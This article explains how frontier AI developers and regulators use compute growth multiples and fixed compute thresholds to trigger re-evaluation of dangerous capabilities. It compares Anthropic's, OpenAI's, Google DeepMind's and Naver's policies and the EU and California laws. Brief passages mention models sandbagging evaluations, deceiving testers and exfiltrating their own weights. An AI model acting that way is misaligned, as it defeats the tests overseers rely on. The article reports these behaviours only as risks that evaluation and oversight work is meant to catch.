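# Compute thresholds as triggers for re-evaluating a frontier model's dangerous capabilities

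## What is re-evaluation, and what makes an earlier result go out of date?

Re-evaluation means testing an AI model again for dangerous capabilities once an earlier test no longer describes it well. It concerns frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. One evaluation can combine several kinds of test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes these tests in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety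 Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies.

Developers judge the results against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons. The higher was the ability to substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI's policy had two similar levels. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

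### How a negative result justifies lighter safeguards

An evaluation result is negative when it finds a model well short of a threshold, and the developer uses it as a reason to keep lighter safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a negative result kept a model at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), whose security measures would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. A model over the threshold needed ASL-3, which required defences against persistent attempts at misuse and enough security to keep criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security measures alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

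Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even without evidence that it had. The company expected that it might be unable to rule out a threshold for long periods, even when a model was not demonstrably close to it. For its two thresholds for automated AI research, Anthropic accepted an easier test, which was evidence that a model could not yet handle a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours.

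As part of the showing, Anthropic also had to find the model unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements that a moderately resourced group could add to a finished model. A negative result of this kind is partly a prediction about the coming months, so it can go out of date.

### How developers train a model and count the compute

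How developers build a model determines what can change in those months. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, and training adjusts these numbers as the model processes data. Pretraining is the main run, which uses a vast body of text and other material. Post-training then includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test before the run ends. Meta's policy, for example, provided for an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint.

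Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks at full speed. Heim and Koessler also reported that training compute had grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

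Developers watch this number because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, falls fairly predictably as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, but compute predicts capabilities less reliably than it predicts loss. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. A plain count of operations also misses progress in algorithms, which get more performance out of the same hardware. Effective compute accounts for both the operations and the algorithmic progress by measuring how much training compute a fixed baseline method would need to match a model's performance.

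### Why developers do not run full evaluations all the time

Although results can expire, a full evaluation, which Anthropic called a comprehensive assessment, takes too much labour to run continuously. Anthropic's staff had to work out who might misuse the model, by what route, and which missing capability stood in the way. They had to design tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test. They also had to forecast, informally, how much scores would rise with more training and better technique before the next round. Much of this work requires people who know the relevant science, because testers have to judge what would really help someone build a weapon.

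Testing also involves elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may score low on a weapons test even if it has all the knowledge being tested. Anthropic therefore committed to testing versions without such safety training, and to giving them at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. Its testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, including expert prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan, run code or call other programs). The testers put their findings in a report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made a decision based on it. Under Anthropic's policy, the testing and the decision would ideally take no more than about a month in total.

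Developers therefore start with a screening test, an automated test light enough to repeat often, to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the developer to carry out the full evaluation. Anthropic had two triggers, a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements in technique. If neither was met, the company did not have to test further, though its Responsible Scaling Officer could still order more testing.

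### Four ways a result goes stale

The most obvious reason an earlier result goes out of date is that the model has changed, since developers keep training their models and releasing new versions. Google DeepMind's policy called for a further risk assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, because the earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks might no longer hold. OpenAI's policy also covered incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one) if their capabilities rose by an unexpectedly large amount.

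People can also improve a model's performance without changing its parameters, by finding a better prompt, building a better scaffold, connecting a new tool, or giving it more inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. Heim and Koessler, drawing on earlier estimates, put the gain from enhancements after pretraining at up to the equivalent of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR records that, because of such improvements, OpenAI regarded any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Anthropic had no metric for this sort of progress, so it used elapsed time instead, with six months as the trigger for re-evaluation.

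A result can also go out of date when access to the model changes, because testers choose their methods with a certain kind of user in mind. OpenAI, for example, planned to fine-tune a model during testing if it was going to release the weights. Results from tests without fine-tuning no longer apply once the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, and OpenAI's policy listed both steps as changes that could make an existing report inapplicable. Theft can also widen access. Anthropic tried to leave a safety margin for a stolen model and for changes customers might make through its fine-tuning products, but conceded that estimating these effects was very difficult.

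Lastly, the original result may have been wrong because the tests were too weak, even if nothing about the model or its surroundings has changed. Testers may have missed a technique that already existed, a fault in the test may have held the scores down, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation to guard against both missed capabilities and deception by the model. European lawmakers also noted in the AI Act's preamble that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market (*Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

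### Fixed legal lines and growth multiples

People use the phrase "compute threshold" for two separate uses of compute in AI governance. In legislation, it usually means a fixed amount of compute that determines which models the rules cover.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the Act as consolidated at 27 July 2026, still gives this figure. The provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Early notice is feasible because developers allocate compute before they start training, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep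 the model secure. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

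The Act's compute threshold has gone out of date quickly because it is a fixed number, while the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that starts level with them will be a sixteenth of their size two years later. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex, described pressure from France and Germany to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to any update and that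 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the figure when the state of the art makes that necessary, but it had not done so by the July text.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than that amount. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, has the full wording, and the National Law Review's summary gives the same figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions.

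Both jurisdictions count post-training compute as well as pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute and because developers fine-tune the same model too many times to repeat the measurement each time. They see the legal threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and would use more precise measures, such as capability evaluations, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

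A fixed compute threshold determines which developers must follow the rules, but not when they must test their models again. Once a developer's models exceed the threshold, they stay above it however much more capable they become. SB 53 largely leaves the timing to developers. It requires each large developer to describe how it determines that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

A compute-based re-evaluation trigger depends on growth instead. The developer takes the last fully evaluated model as its reference model and evaluates again when effective compute has risen by a set factor, the trigger multiple. Suppose the reference model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the multiple is four. For simplicity, suppose also that algorithms don't improve, so effective compute rises in step with the number of operations. The next full evaluation is due at 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The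 model evaluated then becomes the new reference, and the following evaluation is due at 3.2 × 10²⁶. This developer had passed the EU's threshold before the example began, and it crosses California's between the two evaluations, when no evaluation is due.

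## Why let compute decide when to test again?

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows why a developer may need test results long before a model's release, which the simpler rule of testing each model just before release would not provide. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that each AI developer adopt a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it could handle safely and when it would have to stop scaling up. One example is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. METR argued that the developer needs strong security before it even builds such a model, because thieves can take the weights whether or not the model is on sale. The developer would also have to keep the model from its own staff until it could reliably prevent the model from giving this kind of help. Another example is a model able to acquire resources and copy itself,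 which might take its own weights out of the company.

METR wanted developers to make further scaling conditional on test results. Developers therefore need results while they are scaling up, and the amount of scaling since the last test is a natural way to space the tests. METR asked for procedures that catch early warning signs promptly, but it listed how often to run evaluations among the many details that future rules would have to settle. It also used "scaling" broadly, to include better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, so a trigger that counts only compute covers less than METR had in mind.

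### The trouble with fixed intervals

A developer could instead test every six months. Some of those tests would happen before release, but how much the model changed between tests would depend on the developer's pace. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so a six-month interval looks reasonable. But an individual developer's compute grows less smoothly than the average because it jumps with each large training run.

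Suppose again that the reference model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that its developer starts a sixteen-week run of 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations at a constant rate. The run uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations a week, so if algorithms don't change, it reaches four times the reference model's compute after four weeks and sixteen times at the end. A six-month interval that began with the run would expire ten weeks after the run finishes. A fourfold trigger would require a full evaluation after four weeks and another on the finished model.

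Fixed intervals also require tests when little has changed. A developer that trains nothing new for a year would still have to evaluate the same model twice. Those evaluations would have some value, because techniques for using the model may have improved in the meantime. For this reason, Anthropic's first policy combined compute thresholds with fixed intervals. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the company's later revision, quotes the policy as requiring an evaluation after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and another every three months to monitor fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler likewise suggest re-evaluating enhanced versions of a model periodically, as well as whenever they amount to a new model family.

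### What compute has in its favour

Heim and Koessler were defending compute thresholds in law, but much of their case applies to re-evaluation triggers. They credit training compute with six useful properties, of which the most important, and by their own account the most disputed, is that it tracks risk. The link runs through scaling laws, which also explain why a trigger uses a multiple and not a fixed number of extra operations. In its simplest form a scaling law is a power law, in which the loss L depends on compute C as

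L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ

where a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to data, and L leaves out the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Quadrupling C multiplies the loss by 4⁻ᵇ, whatever the starting point. Equal multiples of compute therefore bring equal proportional improvements in loss, whereas an extra 10²⁵ operations would matter a great deal to a small model and hardly at all to a very large one.

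A developer can also estimate compute before training, from the model's architecture and the amount of data. It has financial reasons to estimate carefully, because a frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. With that estimate, it can predict roughly when a run will reach the trigger, reserve testers for that week and tighten security beforehand. During the run, it can calculate the compute used so far from the hardware in use. Neither calculation requires a biologist or a security expert to examine the model.

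With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that uses less compute to avoid re-evaluation gets a weaker model. By contrast, it may be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable. A developer also cannot avoid re-evaluation by increasing compute in small steps, as long as it measures growth from the last fully evaluated model. Two successive doublings reach a fourfold trigger just as one large run does.

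Outsiders can also check how much compute was used, since companies that rent out computing power can confirm a customer's usage without seeing its training data or model design. Finally, cost rises with compute. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. Going from 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations would have raised the bill from about $14 million to $56 million. A developer that can pay for such an increase can usually pay for an evaluation as well.

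These advantages apply to the plain count of operations, but the developers' triggers used effective compute. Heim and Koessler assess effective compute and capability evaluations against the same properties, and both do worse than the plain count on several of them.

| Property | Training compute | Effective compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | As well as the performance measure it relies on | More closely, but imperfectly |
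| Easy to measure | Yes | No, and no agreed method exists | No, especially when showing that a capability is absent |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | Only as an unreliable forecast | Only as an unreliable forecast |
| Hard to manipulate | Yes | Depends on the performance measure | No |
| Outsiders can verify it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Tracks cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |

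Heim and Koessler concluded that effective compute suited internal company use, where staff have the necessary data, and advised regulators against using it for the time being. An outsider who knows only the number of operations can still sometimes tell that a fourfold threshold in effective compute has been reached. If operations have risen fourfold and the developer's algorithms have not become worse, effective compute has risen at least fourfold. If operations have risen less than that, the outsider can't tell, because better algorithms may have made up the difference.

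Developers accept these drawbacks because a plain count of compute misses progress in algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software would steadily lower the hardware cost of reaching a given capability.

### Compute, capabilities and risk

Heim and Koessler give several reasons why even an accurate count of compute is only a crude proxy for danger. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of those the usual pattern returned with further scaling. Capabilities can also appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, partly because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The risk from a given capability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They add that compute could lose its value as a proxy if pretraining became less important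 to a model's final capabilities, though they expected any such change to be gradual.

Ideally, the trigger for re-testing would be an estimate of risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), reports that Koessler and others had argued for defining thresholds primarily in these terms. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a decision-maker needs a single cutoff. Similarly, Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards but still highly immature, and would let them inform such decisions without determining them.

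Capability evaluations are a better proxy for risk than compute and more practical than risk estimates, so developers define their safeguards by capability thresholds. However, a developer cannot easily use them to decide when to run an evaluation, because it would have to run one to get the answer. Compute is the crudest of the three measures and the easiest to obtain, so Heim and Koessler use it only as an initial filter. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and proceed to a thorough study only if it does.

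### Hooker's objection

The best-known critic of this approach is Sara Hooker, who headed the research group Cohere For AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly to support a rule. She mainly criticized the fixed thresholds in the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, but she also named Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as frameworks that treat scale as key to estimating risk.

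Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, new training methods and techniques applied after training. The comparisons show that size alone is a poor guide to performance, but they somewhat overstate the case against compute because they count parameters, not operations. A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on a lot of data.

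Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities a given amount of compute will produce. She argues that scaling laws have held up only for pretraining loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. Coding performance has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been far more erratic.

Some of her objections have less force against a growth multiple. She complains that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that a fixed number will need constant revision, whereas a multiple adjusts as the developer's own models grow. Her preferred alternative is also relative, since she would concentrate audits on the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index that includes compute among other measures. She also notes that scaling laws are more useful for planning the next large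 run than for predicting several orders of magnitude ahead. A fourfold step is about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, well within the more reliable range. The choice of four rather than two or ten still needs a justification, and her central point, that the same growth in compute can bring very different changes in capability, applies equally to a multiple.

### A trigger only has to prompt a test

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that Hooker judges the thresholds against a purpose they were not meant to serve. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which compute determines which models developers must test, and only the test results can lead to restrictions. Heim and Koessler similarly say her essay raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. The Transformer article adds that measuring dangerous capabilities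 directly, without a compute threshold, would require evaluating every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous, and that many start-ups could not afford this.

Using compute to decide when to test again handles false alarms well. Suppose effective compute has quadrupled and the model is no more dangerous than before. The developer spends perhaps a month on an evaluation, finds nothing new and keeps its existing safeguards. Each false alarm does limited harm, and the test itself reveals the mistake. Too many would still do some harm, and METR worried in 2023 that people might not manage to build evaluations that reliably catch warning signs without constant false alarms.

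A compute trigger fails when a model becomes more dangerous without enough growth in compute to set it off. No full evaluation takes place to correct the miss, and the developer keeps relying on the old result. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to miss dangerous models in this way as smaller models improved. Transformer concedes the point for models like OpenAI's o1, which suggested that training compute might be losing its place as the main determinant of capability. It proposes counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning or even on inference, or extending the rules to any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge", and a developer can apply it only with a fair idea already of what the model can do.

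Heim and Koessler respond that improvements after pretraining are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, or match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. That may be enough for a legal threshold, which is only a coarse filter. It is much less reassuring for a fourfold trigger, because the gains they cite, up to five- to twentyfold, exceed the growth that is supposed to require a new evaluation.

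A plain count would barely reflect such gains. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, so it would raise the count from 1 to at most 1.01 times the reference. A distilled model can use less compute than the reference model and still have comparable capabilities. Effective compute could in principle capture both kinds of improvement, since it is based on performance. But the developer would have to measure performance again after each change, and would have no reason to do so based on the number of operations alone.

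## Which compute triggers were adopted, and how were they applied?

Four developers wrote a growth multiple into their safety policies. Anthropic's policy came first, taking effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described the approach as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has a similar rule, which METR quotes in its comparison of policies.

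| Policy | Dates | Compute trigger | Time trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | 19 September 2023 to 15 October 2024 | Every 4x jump in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run | Every three months, to monitor fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, beta framework | 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025 | Every increase of more than 2x in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None |
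| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | From 17 May 2024; version 3.0 was current by December 2025 | Every 6x in effective compute, as an aim | Every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 to 24 February 2026 | 4x or more in effective compute since the last fully evaluated model | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods |
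| Naver | Current in December 2025 | A sixfold rise in performance, with compute as an indicator | Every three months |

These multiples lead to very different testing schedules. In the earlier example of a sixteen-week run that ends at sixteen times the reference model's compute, if algorithms do not improve, OpenAI's rule would make tests due after about two, four, eight and sixteen weeks. Anthropic's would make them due after four and sixteen weeks. Google DeepMind's multiple would call for only one test, after six weeks, because the next sixfold step is at thirty-six times the reference.

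### What the early rules required

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its staff judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said it committed to periodic evaluations because its staff did not know how much more scale it would take to change that, and saw a real risk that the next generation of models would need stronger safeguards. The online critique of the policy's later revision quotes the evaluation rule, and Anthropic confirmed the three-month interval in the changelog to its October 2024 version.

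Some of the 2023 tests had a pass mark set in advance. For autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources and sustain copies of itself, the mark was an overall success rate of 50 per cent on a published list of tasks. A model also counted as dangerous if it could reach the mark after post-training work costing less than 1 per cent of what its training had cost in total. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the security measures protecting it.

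OpenAI chose the smallest multiple and the loosest wording. Its framework called for evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a firmer summary, in which OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models at every twofold increase during training runs.

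OpenAI did not define effective compute where it stated the rule, and it did not name a reference model from which to measure increases. Effective compute already includes progress in algorithms, so the clause about breakthroughs seems to matter only if researchers have found a better method but not yet trained a model with it. In that case, no model's effective compute would have risen.

OpenAI's framework described no separate screening test. Testers were to try carefully chosen prompts on the base model and also test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, all without safeguards. They would then repeat the tests on the model with its safeguards. OpenAI would use the results to rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's autonomy. It would release a model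 only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if every rating was high or lower. To follow the rule fully, OpenAI would have had to do much of this work four times during the sixteen-week run.

Google DeepMind's rule was an aim, not a firm commitment. The framework defined effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common practice of enlarging a model and its training data by the same factor. Compute grows with the product of the two, so six times the compute allows each to be about 2.4 times as large.

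Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations" at these intervals. Passing one meant that the model might reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests, so Google DeepMind would then draw up a response plan. If the necessary safeguards were not ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

Naver's rule covers only the risk of losing control of an AI system. The company aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or earlier if performance has increased sixfold. In the passage that METR quotes, Naver does not explain how to measure such an increase. A benchmark score of 40 per cent, for example, cannot rise sixfold. Naver adds that performance usually improves with size, so the amount of computing can serve as an indicator. If Naver uses compute this way, its rule comes close to Google DeepMind's.

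European regulators have left more of the timing to developers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by training compute, inference compute, time, stage of development or who has access to the model. They must carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and again if their reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

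The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models use a compute ratio to help decide who is legally responsible for a modified model, not when to test it for dangerous capabilities. A company that modifies another developer's model can take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A modification of that size would raise total raw compute to only about 1.33 times the original, far below any of the developers' multiples.

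### Anthropic's procedure from October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold multiple but doubled the time interval to six months. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance. The most accurate tests changed so often that advance approval by the board of directors was impractical, and a fixed test could miss a new risk or indicate danger too early. Staff instead had to argue from evidence that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the same triggers.

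Anthropic's procedure began with the screening test, called a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full evaluation. Staff were to run automated tests in areas relevant to the thresholds, such as coding and science. A model met the standard if it showed a fourfold rise in effective compute on these tests, or if six months of improvements in technique had accumulated.

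Suppose that Anthropic completes a full evaluation of a model on 1 January. In March it screens a new model with three times the effective compute of the January model. No full evaluation is due, and the January model remains the reference. In May it screens another model with 1.5 times the effective compute of the March model. This is 4.5 times the effective compute of the January model, so a full evaluation is now due. If Anthropic had trained nothing after January, the time trigger would have required it to re-evaluate the January model in July.

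The policy set no fixed interval for the screening itself. Anthropic committed to testing its models "routinely" and to screening new and existing ones "as needed". A model could therefore improve more than fourfold and not trigger a full evaluation until someone ran the automated tests. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, which would have reduced this risk for new models. Tracking would have helped less with improvements to a finished model, for which Anthropic relied on the six-month limit.

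If the screening showed that a full evaluation was due, the testers had to test the threats they had identified and argue convincingly that they had left no substantial threat untested. They were also to take account of relevant results from partner organisations and other outside testers.

Anthropic allowed about a month for a full evaluation, and a training run can progress substantially in that time. In the sixteen-week example, a full evaluation that began four weeks into the run would end about eight weeks in. If training continued during the evaluation, the model would have used twice as much compute by the end of it as the checkpoint being tested. The fourfold trigger would not fire again until the end of the run.

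Anthropic called the testers' findings a Capability Report. It planned to ask its own staff and outside experts to comment on the report, and expected to do so before the decision if the stakes were high. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose to deploy the model, they had to send the decision, the report and the comments to the board before going ahead. The same material went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consulted on changes to the policy.

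If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. If the testers could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold, Anthropic had to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need ASL-4.

If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses or moving its weights to an isolated network. If it could not do that either, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. It also had to pause training any other model that reached the first model's level of effective compute, until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. The multiple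 here was 1x because Anthropic wanted to avoid creating another model that needed security it did not yet have.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it also published a review of how well it had followed the original policy, which is available on its public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company found that it had fallen short of the letter of the policy in a few cases, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk.

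One shortfall was that Anthropic completed its most recent evaluations three days after the time trigger's three-month interval had ended. It said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation and had produced better evaluations. It also said that the original definition of the interval was ambiguous and that the new policy had clarified it.

Anthropic also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks listed in its original policy without changing the policy. On one reading of the text, it should have updated the policy too. Anthropic thought the new tests were a stronger measure of whether a model could complete tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

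Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic's examples were best-of-N sampling, where testers collect several answers to a question and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. A moderately skilled attacker could use either. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had substantially understated the models' abilities, but it began to keep a systematic record of such omissions. In its review, Anthropic also conceded that in one area staff had not designed the tests to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer.

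The weak elicitation was potentially more serious than the delay. Anthropic relied on each negative result until the next evaluation, so a result that understated a model's abilities could have misled it for months. The three-day delay would have mattered only if the model had crossed a threshold in that time.

Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The missing techniques give this argument some support, although Anthropic did not say that haste had caused those gaps. The longer interval also gives improvements more time to build up. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements had been worth about a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At a steady rate, that is about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. Six months of such progress would be well below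 the fourfold increase that required an evaluation during training, but the estimate is an average, and a single new technique could bring a larger gain.

Only the buffer shortfall involved a compute multiple. Anthropic did not report breaking the fourfold rule, but it gave no effective-compute figures for any model and did not say whether the rule had ever prompted an evaluation. The only deadline it reported missing was the three-month one. The review therefore offers better evidence about the three-month rule than about the fourfold rule.

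Anthropic also carried out the review itself and concluded that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. From version 2.0 onwards, it committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year. These reviews would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about its models were right.

### Checking the intervals from outside

Developers publish some of their test results when they release a model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports. For earlier results, it directed readers to its overviews for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release.

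Reports of this kind can show how dangerous the testers found a finished model to be. To check whether the developer kept to a compute interval, an outsider would also need to know how the model's effective compute compared with the reference model's, and when the developer tested earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's beta framework and Google DeepMind's first framework did not require the companies to publish this information.

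OpenAI's rule would be especially hard to check, because many of the tests would take place during training, long before a release. Under OpenAI (2023), the team responsible for the evaluations would report every month to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board. Independent auditors would also check the evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods, but the framework did not promise to publish their findings. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version in April 2025, so the twofold rule was in place for about sixteen months.

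Google DeepMind had made a weaker promise. Google DeepMind (2024) called its framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025, so letting a model grow more than sixfold without a test in 2024 would not have broken a commitment. The company was also still exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model passed an early warning evaluation, and the framework left open whether anyone outside the company would be told.

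Anthropic's last decisions under version 2.2 depended heavily on judgement. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

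Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had also committed, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Opus 4.5 served as the reference model, much as the last fully evaluated model did under the fourfold rule, but Anthropic set no multiple this time, so its staff had to judge when a model was capable enough to need a report. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 replaced the policy that contained the fourfold trigger.

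## How is effective compute measured?

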